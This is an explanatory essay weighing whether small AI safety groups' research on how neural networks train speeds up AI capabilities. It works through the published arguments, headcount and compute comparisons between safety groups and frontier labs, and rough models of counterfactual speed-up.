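# Do small safety groups' findings about neural network training speed up AI capabilities?

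## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than a programmer. It runs examples through the network, measures the error, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The standard algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Engineers can train networks and build products on them while knowing little about why training works or what sort of computation the trained network performs.

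Some researchers who study how neural networks train work on AI safety, which aims to reduce the harm that advanced AI systems might do. The companies that build such systems can read the published findings, which could help them make their systems more capable. People in the field have disputed for years whether this effect matters. A common defence is that it is negligible, because the companies have far more staff and money and would have made the same discoveries anyway. The main reply is that progress depends on ideas, and a single published idea can reach the whole industry.

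### Training science and its two uses

Training science here means research into how neural networks learn, including work on scaling laws and grokking. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers can train a series of small models and use the formula to forecast how a large one will perform. Grokking occurs in small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic. The network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then fairly abruptly starts to get the new ones right. Researchers want to know what changed inside the network and whether they could have predicted it. People outside safety study training too. Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview by an AI company, presents a paper by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors, who want a science of learning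 that uses tools from physics and treats training as movement through the space of possible parameters.

A safety group is a team, inside or outside a company, whose stated aim is to reduce risks from AI. A small group has tens of people or fewer. Safety groups have a particular reason to study training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in very different ways. The two may then behave differently on inputs unlike their training data, and a test that both pass cannot distinguish them. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Most current alignment methods change the training data, for instance by adding human ratings of the model's answers, so developers only indirectly influence the computations a network learns.

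The same paper draws on a result in Bayesian statistics that, when data is limited, learning can favour a simple, less accurate solution over a complex, accurate one. The worry is that the simple solution is a shortcut that does what the developers want on most training examples but fails elsewhere. The theorem applies to an idealised form of learning, not to SGD itself. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect the two through experiments on small models, including one in which training first approached a general solution and later settled on a more complex one that relied on memorisation.

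A developer who knows which data produce which abilities can use that knowledge to produce more abilities. People in this debate use "capabilities" to mean what AI systems can do across many tasks, as opposed to whether they behave safely. A capabilities externality is a gain in capabilities that occurs as a side effect of safety research. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three routes to such a gain in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which is about the related field of reverse-engineering trained networks. A finding may directly improve a model, or it may prompt someone else to start a project that does. It may also lead to a tool that shows developers sooner whether a change to their model worked, which shortens each round of trial and error. Hobbhahn and Chan also think that the more useful such work is for alignment, the more useful it will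 probably be for capabilities, in proportion.

Nate Soares is more pessimistic in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Soares expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess of hacks and coincidences. In Soares's view, anyone who understands it well enough to direct the system will also see where its inner workings hold back its performance, and will probably see that first, though Soares offers this order as a guess.

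### The science of deep learning agenda

Hobbhahn had earlier set out a programme for this kind of research in *Science of Deep Learning* (2022). The researcher picks a phenomenon, such as grokking or the point at which language models learn to add two-digit numbers, and finds the conditions under which it appears. The researcher then examines the network's inner workings and forms a hypothesis precise enough that two people could agree on an experiment to test it. Finally, the researcher tries to disprove the hypothesis and, if it survives, extends it to new cases. One measure of success would be whether researchers could predict before training if a network will acquire a given property, using only its size, data, settings and computing power.

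A company deciding which expensive training run to pay for would also want that ability. Hobbhahn conceded that people can use a better understanding of any technology to make it more efficient or powerful. But Hobbhahn judged that most of the projects would help alignment more than capabilities, and that researchers could share the exceptions only with trusted colleagues.

A commenter on the agenda objected that everyone in machine learning would like to know why it works, and that it was hard to see how an explanation of SGD's success "wouldn't be directly a capabilities contribution". In the commenter's hypothetical example, somebody studying training finds that only some parts of a component matter for performance, strips out the rest, trains a larger model with what remains, and gets a better model. The commenter put the burden of proof on those who think the work helps alignment more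 than capabilities, but did not claim that it does net harm.

Another reader answered that SGD works so well that hardly anyone tries to understand the models it produces, so many easy discoveries remain. This is a reasonable defence of the agenda's value, but it weakens the case that the agenda is harmless. A safety group has more effect, good or bad, when it answers a neglected question than when it answers one that many people already study, because someone else would soon have answered the latter. Some of that effect may be on capabilities.

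### Measuring a gain

Compute is the computing power used to train models or run experiments, and researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. The size of one such improvement is its compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new one

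Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score on a test, and a new training method reduces that to 8 × 10²⁴. The gain is 1.25. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a gain of 10. In their example, a breakthrough in understanding how networks pack many concepts into few neurons cuts the compute needed for transformers (the design behind most language models) by an order of magnitude.

Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that the gain changes with the size of the training run. A method might save almost no compute in a 10²⁰ FLOP run and half the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP run, or the reverse. Small groups usually experiment on small models, so they may not know how much their finding would help a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models.

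Whether safety groups' findings speed up capabilities is a question about the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much sooner something happened than it would have without a given piece of work. An improvement in methods can be roughly converted into time. If we assume, purely for illustration, that methods across the field improve threefold a year while compute budgets stay fixed, a gain of 1.25 is worth log 1.25 ÷ log 3, or about 0.2 years (two and a half months) of ordinary progress. A gain of 10 is worth about two years. If budgets grow as well, both figures shrink, because the field would have made the same progress sooner by spending more.

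These values assume that nobody else would have found the ideas. If a rival would have found the smaller idea six months later, the field is two and a half months ahead for those six months. After that, on the simplest view, it is where it would have been anyway.

### The argument for a negligible effect

With these terms in hand, the defence comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Small safety groups account for a small share of the total effort that goes into AI research.
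2. Added effort has diminishing returns: each further researcher working in parallel speeds the field up by less than the one before.
3. Safety groups do not aim at capabilities, so an hour of their work advances capabilities less than an hour of work that does.
4. Others would soon have found what safety groups find.

Therefore the speed-up that safety groups cause is negligible.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the training of models on human ratings), gave the first three in one sentence of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano wrote that safety researchers are few, are not trying to accelerate anything, and work "in a domain with diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort". Christiano also applied a version of the fourth to RLHF, writing that it became increasingly certain that somebody would have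 developed it. Christiano presented all this as a default expectation, which the details of a particular case could overturn.

The premises about share of effort, diminishing returns and aim limit how large a finding's contribution is, while the premise about rediscovery limits how long it lasts. A finding speeds up capabilities little if it is trivial or if a rival would soon have made it anyway. To refute the argument in a given case, a critic has to show both that the finding was substantial and that others would have taken a long time to make it.

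This holds if early gains fade. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that they don't, because a small early push has large effects later while progress is exponential. For this to be right, the early gain has to lead to something that produces further gains, such as investment or better research tools. Otherwise, others make the same discovery later and progress ends up where it would have been anyway.

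The premise about aim needs care when applied to training science. Christiano was speaking of safety research in general, and much of it, such as testing finished models for dangerous behaviour, does little to help a company build a stronger model. Research into how networks learn is closer to what the companies want, whatever the researchers intend. The average for safety research could therefore be low even if the figure for training science is higher.

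A more recent post, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), questions the premise about rediscovery. It discusses efforts to make AI systems better at skills useful for safety research, such as philosophy. The post expresses doubt that such work could be very tractable and overlap with capabilities if the companies have already made all the easy improvements. A commenter replied that companies can push very hard on general abilities and still neglect narrow ones. For example, a speaker of Ainu, a language with few living speakers, could make models far better at Ainu without making them better at anything else. That seems right about Ainu, but it is less reassuring about training science, which looks for facts that hold across tasks.

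### What "negligible" can mean

The conclusion of the argument has at least three readings, and they can come apart.

On the first reading, the claim is that the speed-up is small relative to total progress. If the work of all small safety groups together made AI progress 0.1 per cent faster over ten years, for example, the field would reach the same point three to four days sooner. The four premises, if true, support a conclusion of this kind, but anything further would need additional argument.

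Somebody may instead mean that the speed-up is small compared with the safety benefit. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* says that most practical alignment techniques both shorten the time until powerful AI and improve the chance that it goes well, and it recommends comparing the two effects instead of sorting techniques into good and bad. By this standard, a finding that sped up capabilities a great deal could still be worth having if it did much more for safety, while one that sped them up by only an hour would fail if it taught nothing about safety. The ratio for a given finding can also vary. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) makes the general point that whether research does good on balance depends on how it fits into the wider body of work that will eventually lead to superintelligent AI.

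Finally, the speed-up may be too small to matter morally, though a small percentage alone would not show this. If the arrival of very powerful AI puts billions of lives at risk, three extra days to prepare might be worth a good deal, or almost nothing if nobody would use them well. Christiano guessed that their own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. They wrote that "in some sense this is a big acceleration" and that it would be wrong to dismiss it, but they did not consider it a major downside.

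Conjecture warns that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up. This is a fair reply to an individual who says "my part is tiny", but a weaker one to the argument above, which is already about the combined share of all the groups.

### The reply from ideas

The opposing case is that frontier labs have plenty of people and money but lack good ideas for using them. One of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted saw little sign that current network designs, found mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork", are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. If this is right, a few people who properly understood how networks learn might find improvements that thousands of people had missed through trial and error.

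Hobbhahn and Chan describe the impact of findings as heavy-tailed: most lead to little, and a few, like the original transformer design, change the field. They conclude that a group that has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what publishing a major one would do. Publication also lets every lab use an improvement that would otherwise benefit only the lab that found it. Most readers of a widely circulated machine learning paper care more about capabilities than about alignment, and a group cannot take its paper back once it is published.

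The argument from small shares can still hold even if some findings matter far more than others. Suppose the field produces a hundred findings a year, of which one halves the cost of training and the rest do nothing, and a safety group produces one of the hundred. If its finding is as likely as any other to be the big one, the group's expected share of the year's progress is still one per cent. The reply therefore works only if safety groups are more likely than average to make a large discovery, or if their discoveries spread further. There is some reason to suspect both of groups that do training science, because they look for basic principles and often publish what they find.

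The example also assumes that nobody yet knows which finding will have the large effect. A group that already has a result may know a lot about it, and in that case the group's share of the world's researchers is poor evidence of what the result would do. But Hobbhahn and Chan add that the benefits for safety are heavy-tailed too, so the discovery most useful to a frontier lab may also be the one that alignment researchers most need.

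## How large safety research is beside the frontier labs

The argument's first premise is that small safety groups account for a small share of the total effort. The size of that share depends heavily on whether one counts people or computing power. There may be a tenth as many technical safety researchers as research staff at the labs, but the groups that do training science may have less than a thousandth of the computing power that a single lab uses.

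### What the labs spend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its costs in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI spends even more. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

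These sums include the compute a lab uses to answer its customers' requests as well as the compute it uses for research. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, which is a little over half of the 2025 total. If the proportion held in 2026, OpenAI's research compute would cost about $27 billion.

Research compute covers both final training runs and experiments. A final training run produces the model that the company releases, and mostly applies what its staff already know. Staff run experiments to find out which ideas work, so experiment compute is the closer counterpart to what a safety group does. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and compared the sum with reports of the company's total compute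 spending. Most of the research compute went to experiments. Epoch AI later found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose compute spending is about a tenth of OpenAI's or less. The split is in dollars. Experiments' share of the arithmetic performed is somewhat lower, because they tend to leave more of the hardware idle than final runs do.

Research staff are harder to count than dollars. Published estimates of OpenAI's total headcount have differed by a factor of about two, and these totals include salespeople and lawyers. The ratios below are based on a rough guess that between 5,000 and 10,000 people at the frontier labs do research or engineering on models.

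### Counting the safety field

The usual source for the size of the safety field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations and adds up their staff in full-time equivalents. McAleese estimated that about 600 people work in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The technical figure was about 300 in 2022, so it doubled in three years, while Anthropic's compute spending grew many times over.

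The count is probably low. When a commenter named some missing organisations, McAleese replied that they had not come up in the search. *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page about the field, says the count covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It cites an estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at major labs and universities. The two figures differ mainly in whom they count as a safety researcher.

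Nobody appears to have published a separate count of people working on training science. Five groups of twenty would make 100 people, a sixth of McAleese's technical total, though that estimate of 100 may well be generous. Funding also has to be estimated, since it comes from philanthropists, companies and universities. At $250,000 per person a year for pay, overheads and computing, the technical field would cost $150 million a year and training science $25 million. A further assumption is that a fifth of each budget goes on compute.

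| Measure | Frontier labs | Technical safety field | Training science within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000–10,000 (assumed) | 600 (2025 count): 1 to 8, up to 1 to 17 | 100 (assumed): 1 to 50, up to 1 to 100 |
| Money per year | $9 billion (OpenAI's research compute, 2025) | $150 million (assumed): 1 to 60 | $25 million (assumed): 1 to 360 |
| Compute per year | $9 billion (the same) | $30 million (assumed): 1 to 300 | $5 million (assumed): 1 to 1,800 |
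| Research compute inside Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | 94% | 6%: 1 to 16 | no figure |

The ratios range from 1 to 8 to 1 to 1,800. The rows for money and compute understate the gap because the lab side leaves out salaries and every company except OpenAI. Both rows use 2025 figures to match the year of McAleese's count. If OpenAI's compute figure were $27 billion instead of $9 billion, training science would have about $1 of compute for every $5,400 of OpenAI's, unless its own budget had grown in the meantime.

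Doubling or halving any of the assumptions would not change the order of the first three rows. Compared with the labs, safety groups have little money and even less compute, so they look largest by headcount. Which row matters most depends on whether a shortage of people or of experiments limits progress.

### Which work belongs in the denominator

People who think the effect is negligible have often compared safety research with all spending on AI. Critics object that this comparison is far too broad, because most machine learning work has little bearing on general AI, meaning systems that could do most of what people can do. A better method for spotting cracks in steel, for example, does not bring such systems closer. Safety researchers choose their topics because they expect general AI, so their share of the relevant work may be much larger than their share of all AI work.

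The objection is easier to judge with symbols. Let S be the number of safety researchers and N the number of other researchers. Let a be the fraction of safety work that advances general AI, and b the same fraction for everyone else. Then

safety's share of the relevant work = aS ÷ (aS + bN)

If there are 600 safety researchers and, for illustration, 100,000 others, and all their work is relevant to advancing general AI, safety researchers do 0.6 per cent of the relevant work. Critics argue that this share is larger because much of the others' work is not relevant. If only a twentieth of it is, the share rises to about 11 per cent. But that figure still counts all the safety work as relevant. If only a quarter of the safety work is, the share falls to about 3 per cent.

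The dispute is about how well safety research is aimed at advancing capabilities. Defenders argue that it is no better aimed at this than industry research, and on average is probably worse aimed. If safety researchers were better at advancing capabilities as well as safety, the companies would have to be overlooking research that served their goals better than their own work did. That can happen occasionally, but it would be odd as a general rule, given how much money the companies have at stake.

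The reply is convincing for safety research as a whole, but for training science *a* could be close to 1. Even then, 100 such researchers would make up only 2 per cent of the total if the equivalent of 5,000 relevant researchers work elsewhere. To reach 10 per cent, each of the 100 would have to contribute more than five times as much to capabilities as a relevant researcher elsewhere. That is a claim about the quality of their ideas, which we can't test by counting researchers.

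The choice of denominator also matters less than it once did. The critics' objection was strongest when total spending on AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, spread over many narrow products. OpenAI now plans to spend that much on compute alone. Epoch AI notes that the top labs still do not use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster than the industry's in 2025. But even without the rest of the industry, which the table leaves out, the labs outspend the safety field by a wide margin.

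### AI labour

Comparing headcounts works only if people do the research, and at the labs this is less and less true. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how far Claude has taken over the company's research and development. By that index, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

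The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from staff records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task. A separate instance of Claude graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI in the lead, to AI working alone. More than 90 per cent of the work was graded as collaboration or above.

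If Anthropic's staff did as much work as before and Claude's 26 per cent share came on top, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times what it had been, rather than 1.26 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower, if Claude mostly leads tasks that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. The 26 per cent figure also relies on grading by Anthropic's own model.

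An outside evaluation has not settled the question. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR extensive access to study it, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the key evidence at Anthropic's request. Anthropic said this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

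AI labour should widen the gap between safety research and the frontier labs, though it is less clear by how much. AI labour runs on compute, and the labs' lead in compute is much larger than their lead in people. As AI does more of the work, the ratio of effective workers should move from the ratio of people towards the ratio of compute. For example, if AI did the work of three extra researchers for every researcher at a lab, but only one extra for every safety researcher, a ratio of 1 to 8 would become 1 to 16. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Headcount would then be almost useless as a measure of effort. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the securities filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI,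 and puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

Safety groups can also hire AI labour cheaply. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings with each other. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents cost about $22 an hour, well below what most groups pay a researcher.

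A group of twenty could afford many such projects, and may do far more work than its size suggests. That would increase any effect the group has on capabilities, but not necessarily its share of the total effect, because the labs are buying the same kind of labour on a much larger scale. OpenAI was projected to spend $18,000 on research compute about every minute in 2025.

### Safety researchers on the labs' payroll

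Many safety researchers work for the companies that train the most capable models, so the safety field and the labs overlap, although the table treats them as separate. If "several thousand" is the right count of safety researchers, and it means 3,000, there is one safety researcher for every two to three of the labs' assumed research staff, but some people are counted in both groups.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that safety work took 6 per cent of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Research driven by AI took about 12 per cent in the same week. If half of Anthropic's compute bill for that quarter went on research, a 6 per cent share over the whole quarter would be worth about $300 million, twice the sum assumed above for the entire technical field over a full year. This figure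 probably understates the effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to Anthropic as relayed by IT之家.

A safety group of twenty people outside the labs has a tiny share of the people and a far smaller share of the compute. A team of the same size inside a lab is just as small by headcount, but it may be able to test its ideas on large models with a budget that no independent group could match. Its findings can also reach the people who train the company's next model without anyone publishing them. The argument that safety groups are too small to speed up capabilities much is therefore strongest for independent groups. For teams inside the labs, it has to rest on headcount, which is becoming less informative as AI does more of the work.

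## From a share of researchers to a share of progress

A group that makes up 1 per cent of a field's researchers does not necessarily cause 1 per cent of its progress. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano made two rough estimates of a group's effect on progress from its headcount, in online discussions with other safety researchers. Both estimates support the view that the effect is small, but both depend on a number that nobody has measured.

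### Ten per cent more people, three per cent more speed

Christiano guessed that if 10 per cent more people worked on capabilities, progress would speed up by perhaps 3 per cent. His guess for the same number of safety researchers was less than 1 per cent, even if none of them considered capabilities externalities, because they would not be trying to speed up capabilities.

A common way to write down diminishing returns is to raise the number of researchers to a power:

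speed of progress = k × (number of researchers)^λ

Here k is a constant and λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, 10 per cent more researchers produce 10 per cent more progress per year, and if λ is 0, they produce no more. Christiano's guess implies that 1.1^λ = 1.03, so λ = log 1.03 ÷ log 1.1, or about 0.31. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress only 24 per cent faster, and doubling the speed of progress would take more than nine times as many researchers.

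Christiano gave two reasons for such a low return. The first is crowding, in which researchers who work at the same time try some of the same things and some steps have to wait for the results of others. The second is that each researcher has less computing power. If 110 people share what 100 people had before, each has about 9 per cent less for experiments. The exponent combines both effects, so it should be higher for a lab that buys more computing power with every new hire, because only crowding would then lower the return.

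The same calculation applies to the figure of under 1 per cent for safety researchers. With λ at 0.31, making progress 1 per cent faster takes about 3.3 per cent more capabilities researchers. If the safety field is a tenth as large as the rest, it speeds up progress by less than 1 per cent as long as its average member contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as a researcher who works on them directly. If the average member contributes a tenth as much, the speed-up is 0.3 per cent.

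### Measured returns to research

The best-known measurements of how much progress research effort produces come from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found effort rising substantially and productivity falling sharply. In their main example, chipmakers now need more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as they did in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years for 44 years, there were 22 doublings, each taking about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

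The chip result, in which 18 times the effort produced no increase in speed, combines the effects of crowding and depletion, so it does not show that λ for chips was close to zero. Depletion means that the easy discoveries go first, so the same number of people would make slower progress later. If each doubling was harder than the last, the industry would have needed more researchers every year to keep up the pace, even if they never got in each other's way. Bloom and colleagues therefore give good grounds for expecting research to become harder, but we cannot tell from their chip figure alone whether λ is 0.3 or 0.8.

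There is also a dispute over how to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, accepted that ideas are getting harder to find if equal percentage gains count as equal progress, but asked why they should. Going from a billion transistors to two billion adds far more transistors than going from a thousand to two thousand. This dispute matters less than it might for the question of safety research, because a counterfactual speed-up is measured in time. Suppose the speed of progress is the research effort, N^λ, multiplied by a factor that falls as the field advances. If λ is 0.31, a workforce that is always 1 per cent larger reaches any given level in about 0.3 per cent less time, however quickly that factor falls.

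### Weighing harm against benefit

Christiano's second estimate appeared in the comments under the February 2023 post in which Conjecture warned against small accelerations. It compares the harm that safety research does by speeding up capabilities with the good it does for safety:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety. Christiano put it at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines the field. B is how much a safety researcher who ignores externalities advances capabilities, as a fraction of how much the same person would by working on capabilities directly. Christiano guessed 10 per cent. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. Christiano used a value of 10.

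An example shows why these figures are multiplied. One month of work by the whole safety field produces, by definition, one month of safety progress. If A is 10 per cent, the same people working on capabilities would have produced a tenth of a month of capabilities progress. Because B is 10 per cent, their safety work produces a tenth of that, which is a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. Each hour of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, so the harm cancels about three days of the month's benefit, or 10 per cent. If A is 1 per cent, the harm is 1 per cent of the benefit.

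Christiano then argued that even this was too high. The value of 10 for C comes from treating safety research as about a tenth of all useful preparation for powerful AI, so losing a month of preparation is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research. But in the model, only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer. Christiano thought it accounted for less than 30 per cent of progress towards it, with the rest coming from factors such as better hardware, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people. Multiplying by 0.3 brings the range down to 0.3 to 3 per cent, and Christiano's own estimate was about 1 per cent. Christiano also noted that safety researchers lose something whenever they avoid a topic, which makes avoidance harder to justify.

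The correction for other causes overlaps with the exponent in the first estimate, because both account for the role of compute. Multiplying by 0.31 for diminishing returns and then by 0.3 for other causes would count part of compute's effect twice.

Christiano described B as the most substantive disagreement with the wider safety community. By Christiano's account, critics seem to put it at around 100 per cent, and at ten times the direct effect when they have only "good alignment work" in mind. The results change a great deal:

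| Value of B | Harm ÷ benefit, A = 1% | Harm ÷ benefit, A = 10% | Both, multiplied by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano) | 1% | 10% | 0.3–3% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 3–30% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% | 30–300% |

Christiano accepted that externalities would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and would be a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. The earlier headcounts of 600 technical safety researchers and 5,000 to 10,000 people at the labs put A at 6 to 11 per cent, near the top of Christiano's range. If A is that high and B is 10, safety research would do more harm than good even after the correction.

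C is open to dispute too. According to *a note about differential technological development*, alignment needs both labour that many people can do side by side and serial labour, whose steps must follow one another, and the serial labour limits its pace. If so, extra staff cannot make up for a lost month, and C might be much higher than 10. At 100, every figure in the table would be ten times as large. Christiano disagreed that alignment is serial while capabilities work is parallel, and complained that the claim lacked evidence. But he also expected C to rise as the rest of the world began to respond to AI, because there would be more useful preparation to lose. By that reasoning, a value chosen in early 2023 is probably too low for late 2026.

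In this model, a group's size does not affect its ratio of harm to benefit. A group of 20 typical researchers does less for capabilities than the whole field does, but it also does less for safety, in the same proportion. A small group can therefore truthfully say that its effect on when powerful AI arrives is tiny, but it cannot use its size to show that its work does more good than harm.

### Twenty people beside five thousand

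The first estimate, by contrast, depends directly on size. If a group of 20 works alongside 5,000 capabilities researchers and B is 10 per cent, the group does as much for capabilities as two extra capabilities researchers would, an addition of 0.04 per cent. With λ at 0.31, progress is faster by a factor of 1.0004^0.31, or about 0.012 per cent. A year has 8,766 hours, so each year of the group's work puts the field about an hour ahead of where it would have been.

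The same calculation for all 600 technical safety researchers gives about 32 hours a year. The estimate for the small group is not very sensitive to λ, rising from one hour to three and a half hours if there are no diminishing returns. It is far more sensitive to B. The group speeds the field up by about 11 hours a year if B is 1, and by four and a half days if B is 10.

A recent estimate of the effect of a deliberate delay gives some sense of scale. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the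 group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Two or three days is roughly 50 to 70 times the small group's hour, but the two figures measure different things. The forecasters estimated how much later a milestone arrives if one company postpones one training run while its research continues. Christiano's exponent describes how much faster a whole field moves if more people contribute to it, and the hour recurs every year that the group keeps working. The forecasters' model also covers the period in which AI systems take over AI research, which a formula based on headcount leaves out. Even so, in the forecasters' estimate, a six-week delay at a leading lab postponed the milestone by only 1/21 to 1/14 of that time. A visible change in one part of the industry can affect the final date much less than it appears to, as long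 as most of the research continues.

The same group forecasts larger effects from measures that interfere with the research itself. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research and development. Lifland expects that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A cap on computing power has the largest forecast effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by about a year. These estimates depend on a model's assumptions, but they fit Christiano's view that headcount is only one of the inputs that matter.

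### How long an hour lasts

An hour gained today may be worth more or less than an hour by the time very powerful AI arrives. Conjecture expected it to be worth more, because progress compounds. One commenter replied with the equation for exponential growth, dC/dt = kC, in which the level of capabilities C grows at a rate proportional to itself. Under this equation, a finding that multiplies C by m saves a time of (ln m) ÷ k, the same formula as before, whether it comes early or late, so compounding doesn't make an hour gained today worth more.

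The same is true of any growth, including growth faster than exponential, in which the pace depends only on the level already reached. A finding moves the field to a level it would have reached later, and progress then continues from there just as it would have anyway. Commenters also pointed out that the supposedly small push in Conjecture's graph was large to begin with. It amounted to a doubling of capabilities, or between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe, which is why the graph showed a large effect.

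The effect is different if the pace of progress depends on something other than the level already reached. Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20 per cent a year. After ten years it would be worth more than $12 billion, but if all investment in AI grew at that rate, it would still be the same fraction of the total. The discovery's effect would grow only if the money it attracted then grew faster than the rest, or would otherwise never have come.

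Other causes make an early gain shrink. Companies need years to build chip factories and universities need years to train researchers, and these go ahead at much the same speed whether or not a clever method appears. If the field is working four times as fast when it nears the goal, it will then need only 15 minutes to do what takes it an hour today, so an hour gained today will bring the goal only 15 minutes closer. Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. A researcher at the research group AI Impacts also described an unpublished, informal analysis of limited data on past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances did not seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which counts somewhat against the idea that early gains grow.

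### How far to trust B

The answer depends heavily on B, but B is a guess, and people disagree about what it should measure. In the discussion that produced Christiano's first estimate, another researcher wanted to count only general abilities such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning. Christiano pointed out that companies also gain when safety researchers make a system more reliable or less prone to state falsehoods, because unreliability and false statements keep systems out of many products. The choice of standard can matter a lot. For example, training an image classifier to withstand deliberately misleading pictures tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary ones, so this work has a negative B by the narrow standard, though it may have a substantial positive B by the commercial one.

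B is also an average over very different kinds of work. Christiano thought that research which reveals a lot about what models do internally was particularly likely to have externalities, and much of training science does this. Suppose, as earlier, that 100 of the 600 technical safety researchers work on training science, and that B is only 2 per cent for the other 500. For B to average 10 per cent, it would have to be 50 per cent for training science. If A and C are both 10 per cent, and training science does as much for safety per person as other safety research, its harm would then be half of its benefit, or 15 per cent of its benefit after Christiano's correction.

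If safety researchers were a tenth as numerous as everyone else and each did ten times as much for capabilities (a B of 10), they would be doing half of all the capabilities research in the world, which is very hard to believe of the field as a whole. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made a similar complaint about critics who credit single events with enormous effects. There are many such events, including the decisions of Google's leaders and Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI, and their shares of the credit cannot add up to many times the total. A few people or projects could still have a B of 10, provided that most of the others have much less effect.

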